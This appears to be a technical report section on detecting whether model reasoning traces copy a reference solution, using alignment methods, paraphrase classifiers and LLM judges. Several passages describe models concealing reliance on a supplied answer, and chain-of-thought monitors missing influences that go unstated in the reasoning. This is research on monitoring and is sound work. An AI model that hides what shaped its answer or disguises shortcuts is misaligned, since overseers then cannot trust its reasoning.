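Suppose a developer has 10,000 traces of 200 sentences, each with its own 10-sentence reference solution. Comparing every sentence of a trace with every sentence of its reference produces 200 × 10 = 2,000 pairs per trace, or 20 million in all. Comparing every trace with every reference produces 200 billion pairs, because there are 2,000,000 trace sentences and 100,000 reference sentences. The times below are based on the speeds that Reimers and Gurevych reported in 2019 for one graphics processor.

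| Comparison | Pairs | Cross-encoder | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trace with its own reference | 20 million | 26 hours | about 18 minutes |
| Every trace with every reference | 200 billion | about 30 years | about 18 minutes |

Separate encoding takes about the same time in both rows because it encodes each sentence only once. Newer hardware shortens all of these times, and larger models lengthen them. In *Scalable Attentive Sentence-Pair Modeling via Distilled Sentence Embedding* (2019), the larger version of BERT took about 9.6 hours to process one million pairs. At that rate, the first row would take eight days. Separate encoding was 934 times faster. *Once is Enough* (2022) reported a smaller ratio, about 130, for scoring a query against 1,000 candidates whose vectors were already stored.

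Most systems therefore work in two stages. A fast search picks a few candidates for each reference sentence, and the pair model scores only those. Keeping the five most similar trace sentences for each reference sentence cuts the 20 million pairs to 500,000, which a cross-encoder could score in about 39 minutes at the 2019 speed.

The search limits recall because the pair model only checks the candidates that the search returns. If the search returns 90% of copied steps and the pair model detects 90% of those, the system finds 81%. The missed steps will tend to be the most thoroughly reworded ones, such as a pairing argument rewritten as "the terms are spread evenly around 50". A second search with BM25, which ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight, may recover copies that keep an unusual number or symbol, but it will not help when those have been changed too.

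### Same words, different meaning

A model that can attend to both texts at once may still compare them badly. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tested this with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but differ in meaning. Such pairs were rare in existing data. Quora Question Pairs, a collection of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, had only about 1,000 with identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on it could do well by treating shared words as shared meaning.

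To make harder pairs, Zhang and colleagues swapped words of the same grammatical type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as natural. Most swaps changed the meaning. They made additional paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The complete dataset has 108,463 pairs.

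The table gives accuracy for five models, first on ordinary Quora pairs and then on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The last column gives accuracy after adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| Model | How it compares the sentences | Ordinary pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | separately, ignoring most word order | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
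| BiLSTM | separately, in order | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DecAtt | word by word across both, ignoring order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | word by word across both, in context | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | word by word across both, in context | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and BERT barely beat that before the extra training. DecAtt's 67.4% is slightly below the roughly 69% that a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase". After the extra training, only BERT and DIIN, which combine word-by-word comparison with context, clearly beat both baselines. BERT's earlier training on a huge text collection can't be the main reason, since DIIN came within 1.2 points of BERT without it.

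Training on the extra pairs left BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at 90.5%, but the benefits of such training carried over only partly to other text. Zhang and colleagues measured this for DIIN with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. DIIN scored 70.5% on Wikipedia pairs after training on PAWS pairs from Quora, compared with 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs. A cross-encoder for mathematics therefore probably needs mathematical examples of this kind, such as a hint's sentence with two quantities swapped.

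On PAWS-X, the multilingual version of the test, Fedorova and Musatow report that separate encoding scored 7–10% lower than cross-encoders in relative terms. It made between 1.4 and 1.6 times as many mistakes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint reading, because the models also differed in size and earlier training. The separate encoder was larger, with 471 million parameters to the cross-encoders' 177 million.

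### Same meaning, different words

PAWS penalizes a model that sees a paraphrase wherever the words match. Reworded copying causes the opposite error, in which the model misses a paraphrase because the words don't match. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to write sentences that would cause it. The participants had to keep the meaning of a given sentence and change its structure as much as possible. Each submission earned, in dollars,

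reward = m / (1 + e<sup>5b</sup>)²,

where m is 1 if each sentence implies the other and 0 if not, and b is the pair's score on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity that usually falls between −2.2 and 1.1. An equivalent sentence with a BLEURT score of 0 earned 25 cents, and one with a score of 0.5 earned less than a cent. The instructions warned that replacing words with synonyms would probably not be enough.

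People found this difficult, and only 53.1% of their 5,007 attempts kept the meaning and got a BLEURT score of 0.5 or lower. A leading model trained on ordinary paraphrase data did barely better than chance on the resulting pairs. Further training on such pairs raised its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, by up to 0.307. Training on heavily reworded examples therefore helps here, just as training on word-swapped examples helps on PAWS, and a cross-encoder for copy detection should be trained on both.

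Another neural network decided whether the two sentences implied each other, so some of the study's labels are probably wrong. Mutual implication is also too strict a test for reworded hints. "Match the smallest number with the largest" follows from "Pair the first term with the last term" only if the terms are in ascending order, which neither sentence mentions.

### The LLM decontaminator

A general language model can make the same comparison without training on labelled pairs. The developer describes in a prompt what counts as a match. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, used this to find test questions that had entered training data in reworded form. Their LLM decontaminator has three steps:

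1. For each test question, find the k training items with the most similar embeddings.
2. Put the test question and one of these items into a fixed prompt, and ask a strong model, in this case GPT-4, whether the item is a rewording. The model answers True or False.
3. Repeat for the remaining candidates and record every pair that gets True.

They tested it on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Each test used 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. The scores below are F1, defined as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

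| Check | Algebra | Sociology | US history | Reworded Python | Python rewritten in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The row of zeros follows from the design, because Yang and colleagues had a language model reword each question until checks such as n-gram overlap no longer detected it. The embedding check outscored the GPT-4 judge in algebra and sociology, so the judge's advantage was that it was more consistent across subjects. As in *UGMathBench*, no single embedding threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed rewordings in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false positives in algebra. The judge needs no such threshold. It also scored at least 0.95 on questions translated into Chinese. The same embedding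 check scored at most 0.179 on those questions, although an encoder trained on many languages scored at least 0.939.

These results are from 2023, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was then. GPT-4 made no false positives on MMLU, but the negatives were random pairs of questions, not independent solutions to the same problem. This choice of negatives limits what we can learn about copying from the test, whichever model does the judging.

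### The CoTranslator audit

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish between kinds of borrowing. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a more detailed rubric. It studies teacher models that write traces with the correct final answer in the prompt but no worked solution. The teachers were told to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end. Tang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, the translator, to rewrite these traces to resemble correct traces written from the problem alone.

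To compare the traces before and after rewriting, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as a judge. They gave it the problem, the reference answer and a trace, and it answered four questions separately.

| Question | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace mention the reference answer? | A complete, mathematically equivalent statement of it, even in the opening restatement of the problem | One part of a multi-part answer, or the same number as an incidental result |
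| Does it acknowledge that the answer was supplied? | An explicit reference to a provided, expected or known answer | "The answer is" after a derivation |
| Does it use the supplied answer as a shortcut? | Testing only that candidate, choosing a method because of it, or asserting it in place of missing steps | Checking the answer after a complete derivation, or guessing a candidate from the problem and proving it |
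| Does the derivation stand alone? | A self-contained route from the problem to the conclusion | A correct final answer without such a route |

The judge had to support a "yes" to any of the first three questions with an exact quotation from the trace. It could mark a shortcut as undecided and a derivation as partial or uncertain. These distinctions matter because every correct trace mentions the answer somewhere. In the example of the 56 arrangements, the trace acknowledges the source of the number and uses it in place of a derivation. A trace that derived 56 and then compared it with the supplied value would have no shortcut.

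After translation, traces from both teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, had fewer acknowledgements and shortcuts, and more of the traces contained a complete independent derivation. A harsher version of the original instruction, which threatened the teacher with severe punishment for leaking the answer, still produced frequent acknowledgements and shortcuts. Tang and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels against human labels.

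The labels have some indirect support. Students trained on the translated traces did better, especially where the original traces had leaked the answer early. With Kimi-K3 as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 7.44% to 26.17%. But translation also changes a trace's style and structure, so the gain can't confirm any particular label.

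The translator's input makes the labels harder to interpret. The translator receives only the trace, without the problem or the answer as separate items, so it is rewording text that a model wrote with the answer in view. The judge is instructed to count a shortcut only if the trace explicitly shows that the answer came from outside. Fewer shortcuts may therefore mean that the translator supplied the missing steps, or that it deleted the phrases that revealed the shortcuts. The fourth question is more robust because it concerns whether the steps are present. Their presence matters more for training, but it doesn't show where they came from.

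For the same reason, the rubric would probably not distinguish the reworded copy of the odd-number hint from the independent solution. Both state 2500 and give an argument, and neither acknowledges a source. An audit of worked solutions would have to show the judge the full solution and ask which of its steps reappear in the trace.

### Checking a judge against hint-free runs

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested a judge without using human labels. They ran small models on each problem with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. A response counted as relying on the hint if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Qwen3-14B then read the trace written with the hint and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on it.

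The judge reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 0.62 on SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reliant trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reliant one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The difference seems to come from contradictions in the traces. On GSM8K, another set of word problems, the final answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of reliant traces and 4% of the others. On a second set of everyday questions, the corresponding mismatch was a final answer that appeared nowhere in the reasoning, which occurred in 26% of reliant traces and 7% of the others. The models in this study often calculated one number and then gave the hint's number, which is easy to catch. A reworded copy of a worked solution leads to the right answer without such a contradiction, so 0.87 is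 probably too high for that case.

Some influences on a model's answer do not show in its written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that, in a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that required written reasoning, yet this influence was almost never stated in the reasoning.

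### Longer texts and different prompts

Pair classifiers have mostly learned from short, everyday sentences. Reimers and Gurevych used the standard similarity benchmark, whose 8,628 pairs come from captions, news and forums, and PAWS uses Quora and Wikipedia. Nighojkar and Licato restrict their study to single sentences. None of this data includes algebra or arguments whose steps depend on one another. Fedorova and Musatow warn that cross-encoders may not carry over well to new domains.

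BERT accepts at most 512 tokens for both texts together, which is less than the 657 tokens of an average solution in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*. The compute needed for attention also rises quickly, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the input length. A cross-encoder therefore has to process the texts in windows, which risks splitting an argument, as it does with embeddings.

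Current language models can read a whole trace and its solution at once, so the texts don't need to be split into windows. However, a model may overlook a copied sentence in the middle of a long trace. Asking the model for quotations, as Tang and colleagues did, helps with false reports of copying, because a program can search the trace for each quotation and reject the verdict if it isn't there. Traces from the problem-only prompt in the TeachBack audit averaged 7,459 tokens. At that length, 10,000 traces with their solutions come to about 81 million tokens.

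The wording of the prompt can also change the results, because it defines what counts. Yang and colleagues cite a GSM8K training problem about Diane's age and a test problem about Emil's that differ in little besides the names and numbers. They leave open whether this is contamination. A model asked whether the two problems are the same could answer "no", but if asked whether the same method solves both, it should answer "yes". Likewise, removing the exemption for a final check from the CoTranslator rubric would cause some sound derivations to be labeled as shortcuts. Tang and colleagues don't report how much their counts depend on such choices. A developer can estimate this by running two reasonable versions of a prompt on the same few hundred traces and counting the disagreements.

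Even a judge that is always right about whether two texts have the same meaning can't establish that one was copied from the other. The LLM decontaminator flagged a test problem asking how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, because a training problem asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Two authors could easily have written these independently. This makes no difference to Yang and colleagues, since a model that has trained on one problem has an unfair advantage on the other either way. But a claim of copying depends on whether the text was written independently. If a solver who has never seen the odd-number hint uses the same pairing, the judge should label that trace "same meaning", just as it should label a trace that copied the hint.

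## Aligning a trace with a reference step by step

A whole solution gives a developer more to compare than a single sentence does. Many solvers of the odd-number problem would think of pairing the terms, but fewer would pair them, add up one pair, count the pairs and then multiply, without skipping a step or mixing in another method. An alignment matches the steps of a trace to those of a reference solution, though some steps can stay unmatched. The developer can then measure how much of the reference reappears in the trace and check whether the order is the same.

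### Splitting a trace into steps

The alignment depends heavily on what counts as a step. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, aligned traces from eight models with human solutions to AIME problems, using fixed rules to split both into steps. Their program removes mathematical markup, starts a new step at every line break, and splits each line again at spaces that follow certain characters.

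Such rules are cheap and repeatable, but they follow the typography and not the logic. The odd-number hint has two sentences, and so does its reworded copy. A splitter that cuts only at the ends of sentences leaves two steps on each side, and two steps in random order have a 50% chance of agreeing by accident. Cutting at clauses turns the same hint into a four-step reference:

- R1: Pair the first term with the last term.
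- R2: Each pair adds up to 100.
- R3: There are 25 pairs.
- R4: The total is 2500.

Traces are harder to split than reference solutions because they contain false starts and checks. A model might write "Maybe n squared works. Wait, pair them: 1 and 99 make 100, so do 3 and 97, that's 25 pairs, 2500. Check: 50 squared is 2500." The middle sentence contains the whole hint, and the other two belong to a different method. A sentence splitter leaves the middle sentence as one long step that only loosely resembles each of the four reference steps.

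*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) aligns a trace with a reference without first splitting the trace into steps. A language model receives the full trace and a graph showing which reference steps depend on which others. For each reference step, the model looks for the place where the trace first establishes it. It labels a passage as an attempt if the derivation is incomplete, an error if it is wrong, and a commitment if it is correct and sufficient. Only the earliest commitment for each step counts, so later checks and restatements do not produce extra matches.

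That rule suits grading better than detecting copying. If a trace takes the number 56 from the reference and never derives it, the step would count as absent because the trace has not established it, even though this is a very clear case of borrowing. An audit for copying should still count the attempts and errors as matches and keep their labels.

### ROSCOE's alignment score

Best-match scoring also works in the other direction, from each trace step to the reference. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of measures for grading step-by-step reasoning, give trace step t<sub>i</sub> the score

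a<sub>i</sub> = (1 + highest cosine between t<sub>i</sub> and any reference step) / 2.

The formula rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1. The average of a<sub>i</sub> over the whole trace is called Reasoning Alignment.

The next table compares the four reference steps with a five-step trace that rewords the hint and adds a check. The cosines are invented.

| | T1: Match the smallest number with the largest. | T2: Every such couple makes 100. | T3: Check: 3 + 97 is 100 too. | T4: 50 numbers make 25 couples. | T5: Altogether that is 2500. |
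|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| R4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The best matches are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which become 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, for a Reasoning Alignment of 0.90. Reversing the trace so that it starts with 2500 and ends with the pairing leaves the score at 0.90, because the formula does not use position. The formula also does not limit how many trace steps can match the same reference step. T2 and T3 both match R2 here, and a trace of T2 written five times would also score 0.90, even though three of the four reference steps would be missing.

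Golovneva and colleagues tested this by altering half of a set of reference solutions in known ways and checking whether each measure could separate the altered solutions from the intact ones. They scored each measure with Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the measure is uninformative. On MATH problems, Reasoning Alignment had a Somers' D between −0.017 and 0.025 with all three encoders when steps were shuffled, swapped, repeated or removed. ROUGE-L, an older measure based on the longest common subsequence of words, reached 0.998 for shuffled steps, but only because the altered solutions kept the original wording.

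Reasoning Alignment generally agreed better with human ratings than ROUGE-L did. Five experts rated the overall quality of model-written solutions from 1 to 5. On 200 problems from GSM8K, Somers' D with these ratings was 0.58 to 0.71 for Reasoning Alignment, depending on the encoder, and 0.59 for ROUGE-L. On 151 items from e-SNLI, where the model explains whether one sentence implies another, it was 0.28 to 0.43 for Reasoning Alignment and 0.23 for ROUGE-L.

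So model solutions that resemble the reference tend to be better, at least in arithmetic. Golovneva and colleagues wanted to measure that, and it has no direct bearing on copying. A trace that repeated the reference sentence by sentence would get a perfect score.

### Alignment that keeps the order

The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences, finds the best matching of two whole sequences that never crosses itself. If R2 matches T4, then R3 can only match something after T4. Let s(i, j) be the score for matching reference step i with trace step j, and let g be the penalty for skipping a step in either text. F(i, j) is the best total for the first i reference steps and the first j trace steps:

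F(i, j) is the maximum of:
- F(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j), which matches reference step i with trace step j;
- F(i − 1, j) − g, which skips reference step i;
- F(i, j − 1) − g, which skips trace step j.

The edges of the table, where one text has contributed no steps, contain only penalties: F(i, 0) = −ig and F(0, j) = −jg.

The example uses g = 1 and s = 10 × cosine − 5, so a cosine of 0.8 scores 3 and a cosine of 0.3 scores −2. The algorithm fills the table from the top left, computing each cell from only three neighbours. Bold cells mark the best path.

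| | Start | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **0** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| R1 | −1 | **3** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R2 | −2 | 2 | **6** | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| R3 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | **8** | 7 |
| R4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | **12** |

The cell for R2 and T3 gets 5, the highest of three options. Matching the two steps gives 2 + 2 = 4, skipping R2 gives 1 − 1 = 0, and skipping T3 gives 6 − 1 = 5. Tracing back from the bottom right cell recovers the path. The 12 came from 8 by matching R4 with T5, the 8 came from 5 by matching R3 with T4, the 5 came from 6 by skipping T3, and the last two moves match R2 with T2 and R1 with T1. The alignment matches all four copied steps and skips the check in T3.

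A global alignment works badly when the copied passage is a small part of a long trace. With 100 unrelated steps before the passage and 100 after it, the penalties would cut the score from 12 to −188. The Smith–Waterman algorithm solves this with a fourth option, which is to start again from zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, H(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j), H(i − 1, j) − g, H(i, j − 1) − g).

The edges of the table are all zero, and the traceback starts at the highest cell in the table and stops at the first zero it reaches. The unrelated steps then don't lower the score, which stays at 12.

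This works only if unrelated steps get negative scores. Tan and colleagues print the Smith–Waterman formula, but the pseudocode in their appendix has no zero option and aligns both texts from end to end. It also uses the plain cosine as the match score. Cosines between steps about the same problem are seldom negative, so almost any extra match raises the total, and a long trace will appear to cover most of the reference whether or not it copied anything. Subtracting a baseline, such as the 5 in the example, prevents this. A sensible baseline is a little above the typical cosine between steps of a hint-free control and steps of the reference.

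### Coverage, order and run length

The total score combines several measurements that are more useful separately. One is coverage, the fraction of reference steps that are matched. Adding original text to a trace does not lower coverage, as it does the n-gram overlap score, because the denominator counts only the steps in the reference.

Kendall's tau measures whether the matched steps come in the same order. For n matched steps it compares every pair of them:

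tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 when the matched steps appear in the same order in both texts and −1 when the order is reversed. The matches have to come from a method that ignores order, such as picking the best-matching trace step for each reference step. Needleman–Wunsch and Smith–Waterman never produce crossing matches, so tau computed from their output is always 1.

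The length of the matched run is the number of matched steps in the longest stretch where the matches appear in the same order in both texts, with no more than a set number of steps skipped between them. Four matches in a row are more suspicious than four scattered over 300 steps of a trace.

The table applies these measures to the same five trace steps in three different orders. In the middle row, the step that counts the couples comes before the step that works out that each makes 100. The run allows one skipped step in either text between matches.

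| Order of the trace | Reasoning Alignment | Smith–Waterman score | Coverage | Kendall's tau | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T3, T4, T5 | 0.90 | 12 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| T1, T4, T2, T3, T5 | 0.90 | 7 | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 3 |
| T5, T4, T3, T2, T1 | 0.90 | 4 | 1 of 4 | −1 | 1 |

Coverage here comes from the Smith–Waterman alignment, so it falls when the steps are reordered, even though none are missing. Coverage from unordered best matches would be 4 of 4 in every row. A developer who computes both can distinguish a trace with missing steps from one with reordered steps.

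A high tau is weaker evidence of copying when the reference has few steps. If all orders were equally likely, four matched steps would follow the reference's order by chance 1 time in 24, and six steps 1 time in 720.

### What counts as a matching step

The match score can combine cosine similarity with a check on numerical results. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a set of financial problems with executable solutions, uses the cosine similarity of two steps as their score if their numerical results agree to within 5%, and sets the score to 0 otherwise. The tolerance comes from auditing practice, where smaller deviations usually count as immaterial.

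This partly corrects the tendency of sentence embeddings to miss differences between numbers. "There are 50 pairs" would no longer match "There are 25 pairs", however similar the vectors. But 24 is within 5% of 25, so a miscount by one would pass, and counting problems need an exact comparison. The multiplication also gives a copied step a score of zero if one of its numbers was changed, so a copy check should only lower the score when numbers differ.

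Another option is to compare the types of steps and ignore their content. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) labels each part of a trace with one of 20 mathematical activities, such as "Justify Step", and aligns the sequence of labels with that of a reference trace. Each unmatched activity in either sequence adds a penalty, and the best alignment has the lowest total. Rewording a trace cannot change this score much. But because the labels leave out the mathematical content, two traces about unrelated problems would match perfectly if both set up, computed, justified and concluded in the same order.

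These projects treat closeness to the reference as a good sign, whereas a copy detector would treat it as a warning. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) trains models to answer questions about medical images, and part of the training reward is a Needleman–Wunsch score between the model's sentences and the reference reasoning.

The grading studies give a rough idea of how high independent work can score. In the study by Tan and colleagues, eight models received only the problem, and their aligned steps still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.43 with the human solutions across 180 problems. In *FinChain*, 11 of the 13 models in the frontier group scored between 65 and 67 out of 100 on a measure that weights step alignment at 90% and the final answer at 10%. Neither study included traces written with the solution in the prompt, so the results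 can't show how much copying would raise these scores.

### Seeds, blocks and filters

Software for finding plagiarism in documents often replaces the full table with a cheaper procedure:

1. Find seeds, which are pairs of sentences similar enough to be worth a closer look.
2. Merge neighbouring seeds into blocks.
3. Discard blocks that are too short or too weak.

*Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent system of this kind, entered in PAN, a long-running series of competitions on plagiarism detection and related tasks. A pair becomes a seed if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.35 with one sentence encoder or 0.50 with another, or if a similarity score based on weighted word counts exceeds 0.55. If all three tests fail, the system scores the closest candidates with a cross-encoder and accepts a pair that scores above 0.45. Two neighbouring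 seeds join the same block if the second comes after the first in both documents, by at most five sentences. A block needs at least two seeds.

The low seed thresholds raise recall but also let in false seeds. The later stages have to remove these, on the assumption that accidental matches will usually be isolated.

In long traces that assumption can fail. Suppose a reference has 20 steps, a trace has 300, and 1% of unrelated pairs become seeds, which gives 60 false seeds among 6,000 pairs. If a seed can join any other within the next five steps of both texts, it has 25 possible positions for a partner and an average of 0.25 false partners. If the false seeds are also independent, about 15 chains of two seeds will arise by accident, along with about four chains of three and one of four. Requiring at least two seeds would still flag nearly every trace of this length, and requiring at least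 four would flag many of them. False seeds in real traces probably cluster more than this, because consecutive steps of a solution share symbols and quantities.

The merging rule can also split a match when the trace includes a check. With a seed threshold of 0.6, the running example has five seeds, because T2 and T3 both match R2. Going from T2 to T3 moves forward in the trace but not in the reference, so the rule used by Su and colleagues ends one block at T2 and starts another at T3. The four-step match is then divided into a block of two seeds and a block of three. Keeping only the best seed for each reference step before merging would restore the full match.

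### Merged steps, reordering and detours

Even careful splitting can't ensure that one reference step corresponds to one trace step. If the trace says "25 couples of 100 make 2500", that single step contains R2, R3 and R4, but a one-to-one alignment can match it with only one of them. Coverage drops to 2 of 4 in a trace that copied everything. *FinChain* uses dynamic time warping, an alignment method in which one step can match several consecutive steps of the other text as long as the path never goes backward. A smaller change to Needleman–Wunsch is to add another option to the recurrence:

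F(i − 2, j − 1) + s(i − 1 and i together, j).

When a trace merges two reference steps into one, the alignment can compare that trace step with the two reference steps joined together. It can also join two trace steps to match a reference step that the trace has split. Each added option gives unrelated text another chance to match, so the match threshold has to rise.

Reordering defeats strict alignment more directly, because if a model swaps R2 and R3, an alignment without crossings has to leave one of them out. According to Su and colleagues, an entry in the 2014 PAN competition used Smith–Waterman for passages copied in order. When alignment failed, as it does for summaries, the entry switched to clustering, which ignores order. For mathematics, a dependency graph like the one in *Beyond Input Understanding* offers a more precise solution. R2 and R3 each depend on R1 but not on each other,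 and R4 depends on both R2 and R3. A check that follows the graph can accept either order of R2 and R3 as a full match and still record which one the trace used.

Exploration can cut an alignment short because it adds gaps. Suppose the model tries another method for 20 steps between T2 and T4. The matches before the detour score 6 points and those after it score 7, but the gap subtracts 20. Smith–Waterman then returns only the matches after the detour, with a score of 7 and a coverage of 2 of 4.

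An affine gap penalty reduces the total penalty for long gaps by penalizing the first skipped step more than each later one. The medical study uses such penalties to allow for extra intermediate steps. With a penalty of 1 for the first step and 0.1 for each further one, the detour's penalty is 2.9, and the joined match scores 6 − 2.9 + 7 = 10.1. However, the lower penalty also lets the algorithm join scattered accidental matches. A language model could instead mark abandoned attempts before the alignment so that they incur no penalty, but any step copied inside an attempt should still count.

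### When the logic fixes the order

The failures above can hide copying, but a problem that allows only one order of steps makes independent solutions look copied, because they agree with the reference as closely as copies do. A typical case is solving an equation line by line, where each line follows from the one before. Two people who choose the same method will produce nearly the same sequence, so a tau of 1 is evidence only of the shared method.

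The odd-number reference is almost as constrained. Only two of the 24 possible orders of its four steps satisfy the dependencies, because R1 has to come first and R4 last. If both orders were equally likely, someone who thought of the pairing independently would match the reference's order half the time. Using the one-in-24 figure from the previous calculation therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of 12.

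A matching order is stronger evidence of copying when the steps are independent. The five separate cases of a proof could be arranged in 120 orders, though most writers start with the smallest or simplest case. If the trace and the reference shared an unusual order, or an unnecessary step in the same place, logic or habit would be unlikely to explain it. For example, if both checked at the same point that 3 + 97 is also 100, that check would be stronger evidence than the order of the four steps the argument needs.

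## Separating copying from independent derivation

A model that never saw the odd-number hint might write "Pair 1 with 99, 3 with 97, and so on. Each pair adds up to 100, and 50 numbers make 25 pairs, so the total is 2500." All four steps of the reference appear in order, so coverage is 4 of 4 and Kendall's tau is 1. The trace also shares eight of its 24 four-grams with the hint, for an overlap score of 11.7, compared with zero for the reworded copy.

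Every check so far measures resemblance, which can come from copying or from the problem itself, since correct solutions to the same problem tend to share quantities, steps and an answer. How much they must share varies by problem. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) grouped the reference solutions to each problem by approach and counted how many approaches a model's attempts used. On AIME problems, the attempts used about 1.4 of 3.4 available approaches, which the researchers attribute to these problems having essentially one method. On olympiad proofs, the attempts used about 3.4 approaches. The difference is exaggerated because the proof figure comes from 32 attempts per problem and the AIME figure from eight. Still, a shared method is weak evidence of copying on an AIME problem and somewhat better evidence on a proof.

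### Controls for resemblance

A score is evidence of copying only when there is something to compare it with. The table lists four comparisons, with invented scores, for a trace that a model wrote with reference solution A in its prompt.

| Comparison | Text in the prompt, besides the problem | Text the trace is scored against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect trace | reference A | reference A | 0.84 |
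| Mismatched scoring | reference A | a solution to another problem | 0.45 |
| Hint-free control | none | reference A | 0.70 |
| Mismatched prompt | a solution to another problem | reference A | 0.74 |
| Alternative reference | reference A | reference B, another correct solution | 0.72 |

The gap between 0.45 and the suspect trace's 0.84 mostly shows that the trace and reference A are about the same problem. The hint-free control includes the resemblance that the shared problem forces, which cuts the gap to 0.14. The mismatched prompt also accounts for the effect of a worked solution on style. Seeing one tends to make a model write more briefly and tidily, even if the solution is for a different problem, and tidy traces may resemble tidy solutions. With that effect included, the gap is 0.10. The last row tests whether the trace is closer to the solution the model saw than to one it did not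 see.

The TeachBack audit is missing only the hint-free row, which is the easiest to produce because most developers already generate traces without hints.

### Mismatched solutions in self-distillation

To test whether self-distillation works because the teacher has the right solution, several 2026 studies put a solution to a different problem in the teacher's prompt. Their results also show what this control can do.

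Qiu and Agarwal gave three Qwen3 models MATH problems that each model had failed 12 times out of 12. The prompt included the right solution, a mismatched solution or no solution. The mismatched solution came from the same subject, had a different final answer and was about as long as the right one. The models succeeded on 41% to 64% of new attempts with the right solution, and on less than 3% with the mismatched solution or none. So the improvement came from content specific to the problem. A mismatched solution is a good control because it supplies solution-like text without that content.

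Training gave a very different result. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B students that answered without a separate thinking block. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are valid.

| Study | Teacher's thinking mode | Before training | Correct solution | Mismatched solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Tessier | off | 35.6 | 59.5 | 67.6 | – |
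| Shrestha and Tessier | on | 35.6 | 59.4 | – | 60.3 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | off | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 | – |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | off | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | on | 19.3 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 44.6 |

The correct solution is not the best choice in any row. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did find some benefit from it in smaller models, but they trained each condition only once. The studies also disagree about whether a teacher with thinking off helps. Adhinarta and colleagues found almost no gain, while the other two studies found large ones. But a student's improvement can't prove that the student learned something from the solution, so it can't prove that the teacher's traces copied anything either.

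The control example should come from the same field as the question. In Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, worked examples from general mathematics were about as effective as algebra examples on algebra questions. Physics examples reduced accuracy significantly and caused many generations to repeat endlessly. Used as controls, such traces would score low against any reference and make ordinary traces look copied by comparison.

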